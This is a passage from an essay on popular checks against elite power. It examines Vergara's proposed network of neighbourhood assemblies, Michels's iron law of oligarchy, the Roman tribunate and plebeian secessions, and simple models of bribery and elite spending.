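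A wealth bar is easier to justify when members are elected. Without a rule against patricians, Roman voters would probably have elected some as tribunes. Hamilton's reserved quarter of the legislature would face the same problem, and might need rules about who could stand as well as who could vote. A lottery removes most of the advantage that wealth gives candidates, so McCormick's tribunate could drop the bar and lose little.

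## Would a network of local assemblies be a stronger check?

Camila Vergara objects mainly that McCormick's tribunate is too small. Its fifty-one members, replaced every year, would face decades of law that favour the rich. In her dissertation (as Vergara Gonzalez) and her book *Systemic Corruption* (2020), she proposes a network of neighbourhood assemblies. The United States would have hundreds of thousands of them, and together they could overrule Congress, the president and the Supreme Court.

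### Corruption without crime

The law usually treats corruption as a dishonest act by an individual, such as an official taking a bribe. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig widened the idea to cover legislators who break no rules but come to depend on donors instead of voters. Vergara widens it further, using "systemic corruption" to mean that laws, policies and institutions slowly come to favour the wealthy, which can happen even if every official obeys the law.

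She would identify it by its results, because undue influence is hard to prove. The signs include rising inequality, a widening gap between income from capital and income from work, and a tax system that weighs more heavily on the poor. On this definition a legislature can be corrupt by failing to act, and one of her examples is the failure to regulate finance properly before the 2008 crisis.

Judging by results is difficult because they have many causes. Inequality can also rise because of new technology or foreign competition, and the figures depend on the years chosen. Vergara Gonzalez cites an estimate that the richest 1 percent of American households received 95 percent of the growth in income between 2009 and 2012. Emmanuel Saez, the economist who produced that estimate, later put their share at about half for 2009 to 2015. The drift may well be real, but her definition does not distinguish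 a legislature that serves the rich from one that is merely incompetent or unlucky.

If she is right about the drift, though, a small tribunate could do little to reverse it. With one legislative veto a year, it would leave most new favours to the wealthy in force, along with everything earlier Congresses had passed. Vergara thinks real change might require overturning several laws, executive orders and court rulings at once.

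She also doubts the public would stand by the tribunes. After ten years only 510 people would have served. An unpopular veto could lead to demands for "better qualified" tribunes chosen by election, and she believes the rise of a plebeian political elite was the first step towards the Roman tribunate's downfall.

### From one neighbourhood to the whole country

Suppose Congress passes a tax break for large inheritances, and a bus driver in Manhattan wants to repeal it. Under the plan in Vergara Gonzalez, she could join her local assembly after living in the district for a year, whether or not she was a citizen. The assemblies are for "those who do not rule", so they exclude public officials, judges, religious leaders and lobbyists for the wealthy. Each assembly covers 450 to 600 eligible adults and meets on three public holidays a year. Members who attend receive pay, a meal and childcare.

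A council drawn by lot from volunteers prepares the agenda and gathers evidence. The bus driver needs signatures from a tenth of the members, or about fifty people, to put her proposal forward. The assembly then votes on whether to discuss it further. If the vote passes, members have four months to argue about the proposal online or at the meeting hall, which opens every Sunday. At the next holiday meeting they hear evidence and expert opinion, then vote yes or no.

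If they vote yes, every assembly in the city considers the repeal. If a third of those approve, it goes to every assembly in the state, and if a third of those approve, to every assembly in the country. The repeal succeeds when more than half of the country's assemblies approve it. Vergara estimates that a national measure would take between four and twenty months.

The assemblies could use the same procedure to start a new law, cancel an executive order or court ruling, block an appointment or begin revising the constitution. The procedure has no annual limit, so Congress could not use up their veto with a decoy, as Vermeule feared it might with McCormick's tribunes. Legislators who had voted for a repealed law would lose their seats, and judges who had supported a cancelled ruling would have to step down.

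A tribunate would carry out the assemblies' decisions. Lotteries among volunteers would choose 27 tribunes for the national office, 27 for each state and nine for each city or county. The tribunes could not veto anything themselves. They would present each decision to the right branch of government, check that the branch complied, and investigate political corruption.

The tribunes' role in corruption cases is the weakest part of the plan. Two thirds of them could recommend a penalty. If a court or the Senate then reached a different verdict, the tribunes could hold their own trial and overrule that verdict by the same majority. Eighteen people in the national office could therefore investigate someone, recommend the punishment and make the final decision on guilt.

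The plan would also need a very large number of paid councillors. Each council has one member for every fifty people registered. If all 270 million American adults registered, 5.4 million would be serving as councillors at any time, more than the federal government's civilian workforce. Vergara would pay them the median wage of their district. At $50,000 each, their wages would total $270 billion a year.

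In *The Future of Materialist Constitutionalism*, a review of her book, the law professor Robert Tsai calls the vision "as thrilling as it is improbable". He repeats her estimate that New York State would need about 85,800 assemblies, which assumes 51.5 million residents of voting age. The state has about 16 million, so the number would be closer to 30,000. Even that many assemblies would need a large number of meeting halls every Sunday.

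### Condorcet's primary assemblies

Vergara took the basic structure from the marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician who presented a draft constitution to revolutionary France's National Convention in February 1793. The *Plan de Constitution présenté à la Convention nationale* divided voters into primary assemblies of 450 to 900 members. Any man aged 21 or over could belong, however poor, once he had registered and lived in France for a year. The draft excluded women, although Condorcet had argued for their political rights.

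These assemblies would elect the legislature and could also censure it. As Vergara Gonzalez describes it, a citizen with fifty supporters could ask their assembly to challenge a law. If a majority of assemblies in the district and then in the region agreed, the legislature would have to consider the challenge. If it refused to act, every assembly in the country would vote, and if most sided against the legislature, the voters would replace it.

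Condorcet wanted to give people a regular alternative to street protest, partly because protest favoured those who lived close enough to the seat of power to frighten the government. In the summer of 1793, for example, armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to expel the leaders of the Girondins, the faction closest to him. According to CHNM's *Constitution of 1793*, an entry in an online archive on the Revolution, the Convention completed a constitution only after this purge.

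The new constitution also had primary assemblies, and they approved it by about 1.8 million votes to fewer than 20,000. Roughly a quarter of the men entitled to vote did so, often in public and sometimes by shouting. We can learn little about what voters wanted from such a lopsided result during a purge. The Convention then suspended the constitution because of the war, and Condorcet died in prison in 1794.

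Vergara would nevertheless make almost all votes in her assemblies public. This is a strange choice for a plan meant to protect people from the powerful, since an employer or landlord could find out how each person had voted. Rome's voters passed a law to protect ballot secrecy out of much the same concern.

Vergara's other two models are more recent. Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, wanted the councils that workers and soldiers formed in Germany in 1918 to become the basis of a new state. That December, a national congress of the councils rejected the idea by 344 votes to 98 and supported parliamentary elections. Right-wing soldiers murdered Luxemburg the following month. Vergara takes from her the idea that people learn to act politically by doing it, even when they lose.

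The political theorist Hannah Arendt admired revolutionary councils as places where ordinary people could act together as equals, and regretted that America's founders had left the town meeting out of the Constitution. She accepted that only people who cared about public affairs would come, and that they would form a kind of self-selected elite. In Vergara's plan, such people would make decisions for everyone else.

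### How few people could pass a measure?

Vergara's rule counts assemblies rather than individual votes. Suppose 200 people attend each of 1,000 assemblies. A measure wins by 101 votes to 99 in 501 of them, and everybody in the other 499 votes against it. The measure passes with 50,601 of 200,000 votes, or 25.3 percent.

Parliamentary elections have the same weakness, because a party can in theory win half the districts narrowly and lose the others heavily. But most adults usually vote in a national election, while few may attend a local assembly. If only 2 percent of adults attended assemblies of this size, 25.3 percent of those attending would be about 0.5 percent of all adults.

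Vergara's assemblies would be much smaller at that rate of attendance. In a district with 500 eligible adults, 2 percent is ten people, and six of them could carry the vote. Six votes in each of 501 assemblies, a majority of the 1,000 districts, add up to 3,006 people, or 0.6 percent of the 500,000 eligible adults. The plan sets no minimum attendance.

A result this extreme is unlikely, and attendance could be higher. In *Real Democracy* (2004), a study of about 1,500 Vermont town meetings, Frank Bryan found that roughly a fifth of registered voters attended on average. At that rate, 100 people would attend each of Vergara's assemblies, and about 5 percent of adults could pass a measure.

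Vergara left out a safeguard in the French constitution of June 1793, which allowed primary assemblies in extraordinary session to act only if more than half of their members were present. In her districts, this rule would raise the smallest possible winning share to about 12.6 percent of adults. But if attendance was no better than in Vermont, most assemblies could never make a decision. Adding up individual votes across the country would be simpler and would prevent narrow wins in half the assemblies from outweighing heavy losses in the rest, but it would not increase attendance.

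Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours assemblies chosen by lottery, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that people who turn up to an open meeting are self-selected representatives, since they act on behalf of those who stay away. A lottery can produce a group that looks more like the population. Vergara can reply that a lottery never selects most people, whereas anyone harmed by a law could go to the next assembly and challenge it. This would help people with a serious grievance, but people protecting a valuable tax break could attend just as easily.

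### Would the rich lose their influence?

Bagg, in his *Review of Systemic Corruption*, thinks the assemblies might be as easy to manipulate as parliaments. The risk depends on how wealthy people get their way now. If they do so mainly by holding office, a body that excludes office-holders should be fairly safe. If they put pressure on a few important officials, a network with millions of members would be harder to influence. But lobbyists could concentrate on the councils that set the agenda, and councillors with no party or organisation behind them might be easier to win over than career politicians.

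Wealthy people may also get their way by influencing what others hear and believe, and who votes. In that case, Bagg argues, the same advertising and disinformation would work on the assemblies. He cites Albert Weale's *The Will of the People* (2018) for evidence that referendums tend to help wealthy interests win. He also doubts that discussion would help much, because people often reason in ways that favour their own side.

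According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. If 501 voters are each right 52 percent of the time, their majority is right about 81 percent of the time. But if a campaign misleads them enough to reduce each voter's chance of being right to 48 percent, the majority is right only about 19 percent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

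Bagg would put more effort into building mass political parties, supported by labour unions and other local organisations whose members meet regularly. He points out that some parties have defended ordinary people's interests much better than others, so the failings of today's parliaments are not inevitable. He would still use bodies chosen by lottery to oversee officials, which requires impartial judgement. But resisting the rich requires solidarity. He doubts that plebeian institutions can create it, and that doubt applies especially to neighbours who meet three times a year without a common goal.

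Luxemburg's experience gives Vergara a good reply. Germany's Social Democrats were a mass party with strong unions behind them, and Luxemburg turned to the councils because she thought the party had betrayed the workers once in government. Unions could also use the assemblies. If six people can carry a vote, a union that wants to repeal a law has a strong reason to get its members to the meeting.

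But an employers' association or a large church could do the same. Poorly attended assemblies would give most power to groups that were already organised. That supports Bagg's view that building organisations matters more than designing new procedures, although a union might find it easier to recruit if its members had real decisions to make.

Tsai raises a different problem. He argues that the many can also dominate, as white majorities in the United States did when they used local and state institutions to control minorities. Vergara would ban discriminatory speech in the assemblies and forbid constitutional changes that violated equal liberty. But the judges who enforced equal liberty could lose their posts if most assemblies disliked a ruling. Tsai suggests that a popular power over the courts might have been useful against *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation.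 But a vote of the assemblies to overturn it would probably have failed in 1896.

He suggests a national referendum as a more modest step, perhaps with a supermajority or two votes some time apart. In 2018 Florida's voters used a state referendum to restore voting rights to 1.4 million people with criminal convictions. But the next year the legislature required them to pay outstanding fines and fees first, which kept many from voting. Vergara's tribunate is partly meant to deal with this kind of evasion.

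Flohr (2025), in *Mikkel Flohr reviews Systemic Corruption*, objects that Vergara settles for checking elites when she could try to end the division between rulers and ruled. He has a point about her theory, which treats the division as permanent. But the assemblies she proposes could repeal any law and rewrite the constitution, so they would do a good deal of ruling themselves.

### Porto Alegre, Venezuela and Chile

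No country has tried Vergara's plan, but several have given local meetings a role in government. In 1989 the Workers' Party took office in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre and began letting residents help decide how to spend the city's investment budget. People voted on priorities at open district meetings and elected delegates to work out the details. Fewer than 1,000 people took part in 1990, but by the end of the decade more than 20,000 took part each year, about 2 percent of the city's adults.

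Although attendance was low, poorer residents came in large numbers, and the well-off did not dominate the meetings. The city greatly extended its sewers and paved roads in poor districts. Sónia Gonçalves (2014) compared Brazilian municipalities and found that those with participatory budgets spent more of their money on sanitation and health, and that fewer of their infants died. Cities that chose this system may have differed in other ways, but her comparison is much better evidence than one city's success.

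The meetings differed from Vergara's assemblies in ways that probably helped. They dealt with streets and drains, which gave national lobbies little reason to interfere. Districts that brought more people to the meetings received more delegates, which rewarded attendance. In Vergara's plan, an assembly of ten would count as much as one of 400. The residents could not veto laws, and they depended on the mayor's support. After the Workers' Party lost the city in 2004, its successors gave the process less money and attention, and in 2017 the mayor suspended it. Bagg could take this as evidence that participation needs a committed party, and Vergara could take it as evidence that participation needs constitutional protection.

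Venezuela came closer to the scale she has in mind. A 2006 law promoted communal councils, each covering about 200 to 400 families in cities and fewer in the countryside. Residents aged 15 and over could vote in their local assembly on projects such as housing repairs and water pipes. Venezuelans formed tens of thousands of councils, and surveys from the late 2000s suggest that perhaps a third of adults took part, many of them poor. A later law required at least 30 percent attendance at a first meeting or 20 percent at a second.

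The councils had to register with the national government, relied on it for most of their money, and had no power to overrule President Hugo Chávez. His supporters were more likely to take part than his opponents. Venezuela therefore shows that a country can get large numbers of people into neighbourhood assemblies, but not that the assemblies will check its rulers. Vergara would give her assemblies the power to overrule a president and fund them through their own national tax, although officials would still have to collect the tax and hand it over.

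Chile's experience is a test of whether people who attend meetings want the same things as everyone else. In 2016, about 200,000 people, or less than 2 percent of adults, discussed a new constitution in local meetings called cabildos and in other consultations. Many more cabildos formed during the mass protests of 2019, but nobody reliably counted attendance. In 2020, 78 percent of voters chose to replace the constitution, on a turnout of 51 percent.

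An elected convention of 155 members wrote the draft. It had to consider any proposal with 15,000 signatures, and nearly a million people signed at least one. On 4 September 2022 voters rejected the draft by 62 percent to 38. Voting was compulsory this time, and 86 percent of the electorate took part. Opposition was particularly strong in the poorest municipalities. False claims about the draft, such as that the state would take people's homes, may have reduced support for it. The convention's scandals and disagreement over its plan for a "plurinational" state that recognised Indigenous nations may have done so too.

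The cabildos had no legal power, and the convention could write what it liked. Under Vergara's plan, an elected convention would have to turn the assemblies' proposals into a draft without adding any of its own. The draft would then need the approval of a simple majority of the assemblies, with no national ballot. If the people who attended had resembled the most active participants in Chile's process, the assemblies might have adopted a constitution that most Chileans did not want.

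Vergara could answer that people who had spent months discussing the draft would be better judges than voters who knew it mainly from advertisements. That may be true, but people who stayed away from the assemblies would also have to live under the constitution. The assemblies could instead propose and discuss measures and leave the final decision to a national ballot, where the organised few who can dominate a poorly attended meeting would have one vote each, like everyone else.

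## Why are offices meant for ordinary people captured by elites?

The organised few can also come from inside an institution. In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued that socialist parties and trade unions, which workers had founded to gain power for themselves, had fallen under the control of their own officials. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, where he had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

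This kind of drift can happen without a corrupt outsider, but an office can also fail because rich or powerful people bribe its holders, promise them careers, control what they hear or decide who gets the job. A remedy for drift may not work against outsiders. For example, a short term gives an official little time to become entrenched, but it also makes a newcomer depend on whoever explains the work.

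### How leaders become indispensable

In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book, Michels calls organisation the weapon of the weak, because a worker alone is defenceless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot meet regularly or settle every dispute themselves, so they appoint delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and he could not negotiate over wages until every member had signed a written authority. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot or had members take turns serving.

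As the work grew, delegates needed to know the law, speak well and handle complicated business, so unions stopped choosing them by chance. While other members were busy earning a living, delegates learned on the job how to run a meeting, when to propose a motion and how to word a question so that a hostile majority would vote their way. Members could still dismiss them in theory, but had nobody ready to take over.

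Officials also came to have a stake in keeping their posts. Of the 141 students at the German party's training school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Leaders could respond to members' criticism by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Socialists in the Italian parliament gave up their seats in a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

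Michels summed up his law as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He blamed oligarchy more on leaders' skills than on their characters, so in his view replacing bad leaders with honest ones would not help much.

Michels explained away evidence against his iron law of oligarchy. When leaders gave way to their members, he said they were mostly pretending, or trying to keep younger rivals out. But members have some control over a leader who obeys them for fear of a rival, and this is roughly what voters hope for from elections. Michels also thought the masses would always be incapable of governing, and he later joined Mussolini's Fascist party.

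McCormick's tribunes would leave after a year, before they could make themselves indispensable, but their permanent staff would stay. After ten years, a chief clerk who had arranged every hearing would know far more than the 51 new tribunes, and Michels's argument about indispensable leaders would apply to the clerk.

### Printers and wikis

The best-known exception to the iron law of oligarchy is a union of American printers. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, where two permanent parties competed for office and members regularly voted incumbents out. The study used the union's history, its election records and interviews with about 500 members in New York. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials, so a president who lost an election could return to the print shop without losing much income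 or status. They also worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together in clubs and sports teams, where opponents of the leadership could organise. The three sociologists thought such conditions were rare, though a study of one union cannot establish how rare they are.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law on a much larger sample. They analysed every edit from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis (websites that volunteers write and edit together) on a commercial host called Wikia. When the number of registered contributors grew to about 2.7 times its previous size (one log unit), the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator were 19 percent lower. If that relationship holds over a wider range, tenfold growth would cut the odds by nearly 40 percent. Growth of 1 percent in the number of accounts went with a 3 percent rise in administrators'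 own administrative edits and a 5 percent rise in the number of experienced editors' contributions that administrators reversed.

The fall in appointments is good evidence that early members keep the formal positions. The reversals are weaker evidence that administrators serve themselves, because some of the reversed edits may have been bad, and most contributors may have supported the administrators.

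Such support matters under the sociologist Darcy Leach's definition of oligarchy. In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), she argued that an organisation is an oligarchy only if an entrenched minority holds power illegitimately and usually gets its way even against the majority. By this test, a long-serving leader whom members freely support is not an oligarch, but a clique without titles can be an oligarchy. Thomas Diefenbach went further in *Why Michels' "Iron Law of Oligarchy" Is Not an Iron Law* (2019), examining Michels's arguments one by one and concluding that they describe dangers members can prevent. Shaw and Hill also found that some wikis stayed more democratic than others. Michels probably identified a tendency, which is strongest in large organisations whose leaders have a lot to lose by leaving.

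### Tribunes with careers

Rome's tribunes had less opportunity to entrench themselves, since they normally served for one year. But many came from wealthy plebeian families and hoped to become praetors and consuls, for which they needed influential friends. These men expected to join the nobility within a few years, if their families had not already done so, and annoying the Senate put that at risk. The nobles therefore did not have to bribe them, which helps to explain why, in Taylor's account, most tribunes between 287 and 133 BC worked with the Senate.

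In 122 BC the Senate used one tribune to defeat another. Gaius Gracchus had become very popular through laws that helped the poor. Plutarch writes in *Life of Caius Gracchus* that Livius Drusus, a rich and well-born fellow tribune, used his influence to help the Senate by offering the people more than Gaius did. When Gaius proposed two colonies of respectable citizens, Drusus proposed twelve, each for 3,000 of the poor. Gaius charged rent on the public land he distributed, so Drusus offered to abolish it. Plutarch adds that the senators supported Drusus, though they had accused Gaius of courting the crowd.

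Drusus also let others manage the colonies and their money, which made him look more honest than Gaius, who did much of this work himself. Gaius lost support while away founding a colony at Carthage. He failed to win a third term, and died in 121 BC when a consul led armed men against his followers. The Romans founded few if any of Drusus's twelve colonies. Plutarch wrote long afterwards and could only guess at what Drusus wanted, but a rule against bribery would not have stopped Drusus, because the voters had a choice and preferred the larger offer.

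In about 81 BC, the dictator Sulla cut the tribunes' powers and barred former tribunes from holding any other office. According to Mommsen's nineteenth-century *The History of Rome*, Sulla thought the Senate could not govern without the tribunate but that the office tended to produce revolutions. Appian reports that men of reputation or family then avoided the tribunate. A ban like this removes the main reward that nobles can offer a tribune, but Sulla used it to keep ambitious people out of an office he wanted to be weak. The Romans lifted the ban in 75 BC and restored the tribunes' full powers in 70.

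Augustus, the first emperor, took over the tribunes' powers without holding the office. He could not be a tribune because he was a patrician by adoption, but in 23 BC the Senate and people gave him a tribune's power for life. Ten tribunes still took office every year, but none could stop him. Later emperors counted the years of their reigns by how long they had held this power.

### The men who filled the bags

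Florence drew its priors by lot from bags of approved names, which should have made capture harder. When Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his party kept the draw but took control of the bags. The officials in charge of them, the *accoppiatori*, could now pick a few reliable names for each draw instead of including every approved name, a method Florentines called election "by hand". If they filled eight places from a bag holding only ten allies' names, no opponent could win even if the draw was fair. Opponents restored the ordinary lottery several times, the last in 1465, and each time the Medici party brought back selection by hand.

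A modern tribunate would need similar officials to keep the register, decide who was too wealthy and excuse people who could not serve. McCormick's wealth bar would give these officials more discretion than an open draw, because valuing a family business or a trust takes judgement. They could publish the full pool before each draw so that outsiders could check it, though the people in it would lose some privacy.

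### Power that the law does not assign

Elites may respond to a new check by spending more on ways around it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) present an economic model of this response in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. They distinguish de jure power, which the law assigns, from de facto power, which people get through money, organisation or force. An elite has few members, so each gains enough from favourable policy to be willing to pay for it. Ordinary citizens are numerous, and each is tempted to leave the effort to others.

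In a simplified version of the model, the elite spends x on informal power, and each unit of spending buys φ units of power. The citizens' strength is ω, which varies unpredictably, plus η, the legal power that a new institution gives them. The elite gets its way if φx is greater than ω + η. If winning is worth R to the elite, and F(z) is the probability that ω is less than z, the elite chooses x to maximise

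R × F(φx − η) − x.

The elite stops spending when one more unit would bring in only one unit of expected benefit. At that point R × φ × f(φx − η) = 1, where f is the probability density of ω. The legal power η appears only inside the margin φx − η. If η rises, the elite therefore spends just enough more to restore the old margin. Its chance of winning stays the same, so the new institution costs it money without changing policy.

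Suppose R is 10, φ is 1 and ω is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. The elite spends 2.3 when η is zero and 4.3 when η is 2, and wins 90 percent of the time in both cases. It gives up only when η exceeds about 6.7, because it would then have to spend more than it expected to gain. If a reform halves φ, so that money buys half as much influence, the elite gives up once η exceeds about 2.4, and below that it wins 80 percent of the time. A modest veto might therefore achieve little alone but much more when combined with limits on what money can buy.

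The offset is exact only under convenient assumptions, such as a constant price for influence, but the general pattern is fairly common. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the American South, where Black men gained the vote after the Civil War but planters kept control of labour through violence, economic pressure and, later, laws that took the vote away.

### Lotteries, short terms and narrow tasks

Reformers can try to make officials harder to influence by changing the selection method and the duties of the office. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg names three ways powerful people influence career officials. They help decide who gets the job, they can advance or damage an official's career, and they benefit from assumptions the political class shares. A lottery prevents the first and weakens the other two, since most people drawn for a seat have no political career to protect. Someone could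 still try to bribe or threaten them, but Bagg thinks the authorities can police bribes and threats more easily than an unspoken understanding about a future job.

He nevertheless opposes legislatures chosen by lot. Their members would need years to learn how to weigh many issues against one another, and by then they would have careers and factions of their own. With shorter terms, they would rely even more on the staff who frame their choices. He would instead have randomly chosen citizens sit on an oversight jury for a few days or weeks to decide a narrower question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a company over a defined public interest. Advocates for each side would present the evidence, and service would be compulsory.

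McCormick's tribunes would have a harder job than these jurors, because they would first have to choose a law from everything Congress had passed that year. Bagg thinks open-ended tasks of this kind leave newcomers dependent on staff. If outside groups could petition for a hearing, the staff would have less control over the choice, though the best-organised groups would probably submit most of the petitions.

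Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, raise similar worries about a proposed national chamber whose members, chosen by lot, would serve five years or a renewable two-year term. Members who stayed on could keep their preferred committee seats. Owen and Smith warn that a small membership, long service and specialised roles would invite lobbying and bribery. Members would also have no political party, which at its best monitors its legislators and limits what any one of them can trade away.

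Owen and Smith prefer the Athenian method. Each year Athens drew 6,000 citizens by lot, then used further lotteries to assign them to courts of 501 to 1,501 jurors that sat for a single day. For a modern legislature, they suggest drawing panels of 150 to 300 by lot from a pool of 6,000. Each panel would review one issue that someone else had put on the agenda. They note that even the longest citizens' assemblies on complex constitutional questions needed no more than 25 days.

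These panels would give up experience in return for independence. Their members might understand one bill well, but nobody would remember what a minister had promised the previous panel. A tribunate could retain some experience by replacing only half its members every six months. But the longer-serving half would then know the procedures and could lead the newcomers, which is how Michels thought oligarchies began.

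Pay involves a similar compromise. If tribunes earned far more than their usual income, losing the salary at the end of the term would be painful, and they would be more tempted by a company's offer of a well-paid job. The printers' experience suggests paying people roughly what they already earn, with a decent minimum for those who earn little.

A ban on later employment would have to be narrower than Sulla's. The tribunate could review any federal law, so almost every large employer would have an interest in its decisions. If the ban covered all these employers, a tribune who had been a bus driver might be unable to return to that job. It would be better to audit former tribunes' finances for several years and investigate gifts or unexplained jumps in income.

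### The price of 26 votes

Suppose a company wants to protect a law from McCormick's tribunate and offers 26 of the 51 members $5 million each, about twice what a person on $60,000 a year earns in forty years. The bribes would cost $130 million. Meta planned to spend as much as $145 billion on capital in 2026, and $130 million is about 0.09 percent of that.

The company would often need to win over fewer than 26 members. If 35 members favoured a veto, it could defeat the veto by winning over ten of them, for $50 million. If a veto required a 60 percent majority, or 31 votes, the company would have to win over only five, for $25 million.

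Yearly rotation makes the company pay again for each new tribunate. Buying a majority every year for ten years would cost $1.3 billion, still less than 1 percent of Meta's planned spending for one year. Exposure is a more serious risk, because the company would have to approach 26 strangers every year, whereas a briber in a legislature whose members stay for decades has time to learn whom to trust. If each stranger had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would be 41 percent in any year and 99.5 percent over ten years.

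A secret ballot raises the price of buying votes because a tribune can take the money and still vote either way. The company could promise to pay only if the veto failed, but then a tribune's own vote would affect the payment only if it decided the result. If the other 50 members were each equally likely to vote either way, this would happen about 11 percent of the time, so the $5 million would be worth only about $560,000 as an incentive to change one's vote. To restore the full incentive, the company would have to promise about $45 million to each of the 26, or nearly $1.2 billion in all.

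Open voting can make bribery much cheaper. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that a briber can promise each member of a voting body a large sum if their vote is decisive and a token sum if it is not. Each member does better by accepting, whatever the others do. If well over half accept, no single vote is decisive, so the briber pays only the token sums.

Owen and Smith point out that secret ballots can make members less accountable to one another and to the public. Secret ballots would also make it harder for next year's tribunes to indict a corrupt predecessor, because they would have to trace the money without knowing how anyone had voted. But voters cannot dismiss a tribune anyway, so they lose little if the final vote is secret and the hearings are public.

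Hiding who will make the decision is safer still. By the fourth century BC, Athenian litigants did not know which jurors would hear their case until the day of the trial. If a panel were drawn this way from a pool of 6,000 people who all opposed the company, the company would have to bribe 3,001 of them for a better than even chance of controlling the panel. That would cost about $15 billion, and some of them would almost certainly reveal the bribes. A tribunate that meets in public for a year cannot hide its members this way. Even so, the company might prefer to spend its $130 million on advertisements and favorable research about the law, which would be legal and would still reach the tribunes.

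## What makes the powerful obey a popular veto?

Even an unbribed tribunate can only declare a law void. Officials still have to stop applying it, and 51 citizens without soldiers could not force them to. Rome's tribunes commanded no troops either. Ancient writers traced the tribunes' power to the secessions of the plebs, mass walkouts traditionally dated to 494, 449 and 287 BC. People whom Rome needed as soldiers and workers left the city and stayed away until they won concessions.

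### Leaving Rome

Debt caused the first secession. Many plebeians could not repay their loans, creditors abused them, and the consuls still expected them to fight. In Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), the soldiers first think of killing the consuls to escape their military oath, but learn that a crime cannot cancel a religious duty. A man named Sicinius persuades them to march instead to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles from Rome, where they build a fortified camp and wait for some days without attacking anyone.

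According to Livy, the city panicked. The patricians feared the plebeians who had stayed behind, and could not decide whether they wanted them to leave too. They wondered what would happen if a foreign war began while the army was camped on a hill. The Senate sent Menenius Agrippa, who came from a plebeian family, to tell the camp a fable in which the hands, mouth and teeth resent feeding the idle belly, so they starve it, and the whole body wastes away.

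He had a point, since people who stop work usually suffer too. But the plebeians may have had less to lose than he implied. Plutarch reports their complaint that any part of Italy would give them air, water and a grave, and that Rome offered nothing more except wounds and death in defence of the rich. The settlement gave them tribunes whom nobody was allowed to harm.

In 449 BC the plebeians withdrew again to bring down a group of ten men. The ten had replaced the usual magistrates while they wrote a law code, and had begun to rule as tyrants. The settlement restored the tribunes. In 287 BC the plebeians withdrew to the Janiculum, a hill across the Tiber, and returned once their assembly's resolutions bound everyone.

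It is uncertain how much of this happened. The classicist James Macksoud points out that only two substantial accounts of the first secession survive, by Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus. Both wrote in Rome under Augustus, more than four centuries later. Modern historians disagree about how far to trust such writers, as Fronda (2005) explains in a book review. Tim Cornell thinks they preserved a core of truth under later embellishment, while Gary Forsythe doubts that we can know many details. In *The Decemvirate and the Second Secession of the Plebs (451-449 BC)*, Meunier (2023) treats the story of 449 as partly mythical.

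Most historians accept the secession of 287, which took place within a few generations of the first Roman historian. Some suspect that later writers modelled the two earlier secessions on it. In *Mobility and Secession in the Early Roman Republic*, Bradley (2017) defends the earlier two, arguing that Greek history offered Romans no close parallel to copy for a mass walkout that ended a bitter dispute without bloodshed. That is only modest evidence, since people can invent unusual stories. The tribunate is better evidence, because something must have made the nobles accept an office that could constantly obstruct them.

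Bradley thinks the plebeians were threatening to leave Rome for good. People in central Italy often moved between cities, and ancient writers say that a Sabine leader, Attus Clausus, had brought about 5,000 followers to Rome in 504 BC and received land for them. In Dionysius's account, a plebeian leader proposes founding a new city. Mommsen wrote that the first secession showed even the most stubborn nobles that they faced economic ruin.

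The nobles' losses from a plebeian secession would have depended on who left. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano thought most plebeians were too poor to qualify for the army, which would help explain why they needed two centuries to win their demands. Bradley thinks the plebeians were a mixed group that included many soldiers, as the ancient accounts suggest.

### The price of defiance

A legal veto holds when defying it would cost the powerful more than obeying it. A simple model makes the comparison explicit. Let Y be total output over the period that a dispute might last, and s the share of it that people can stop by withdrawing their work. Let p be the chance that the withdrawal holds, and C the cost to the elite of conceding. The elite concedes if

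p × s × Y > C.

Suppose a withdrawal has a 0.5 chance of holding, output is 100 and the concession would cost the elite 20. If people can stop 60 percent of output, the elite expects to lose 30 by refusing, so it concedes. If they can stop only 10 percent, it expects to lose 5 and refuses. Refusing becomes the worse choice for the elite above 40 percent. At 10 percent, even a withdrawal certain to hold would cost the elite only 10, so better organisation alone could not win this concession. Workers whom an employer can easily replace are in this position, which is why Gourevitch defended their right to occupy the workplace. Even with a 0.5 chance of holding out, they could still win a concession that cost the elite less than 5.

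The length of the withdrawal also matters. If a city produces 100 units a year and the people who withdraw produce 60 of them, the city loses 5 units when they stop work for a month and 60 units every year when they move away for good. The withdrawal of Rome's plebeians was therefore a greater threat if they meant to leave permanently than if they were on strike.

A veto can affect the result by raising p, the chance that people act against the elite. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that citizens can restrain a ruler only if enough of them react to the same abuse. A constitution helps by settling in advance which acts they should resist. Suppose people can stop 30 percent of output. If p is 0.5, the elite expects to lose 15 percent of output by refusing, which is less than it would lose by obeying, so it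 refuses. If open defiance of a tribunate angers enough people to raise p to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 24 percent, which is more than it would lose by obeying, so it gives way. The veto works in this example only because people could already stop some output.

They must also be able to use it in time. Appian says that when Tiberius Gracchus made his fatal attempt to win a second term, his supporters in the countryside were busy with the harvest, so he had to rely on the people of the city.

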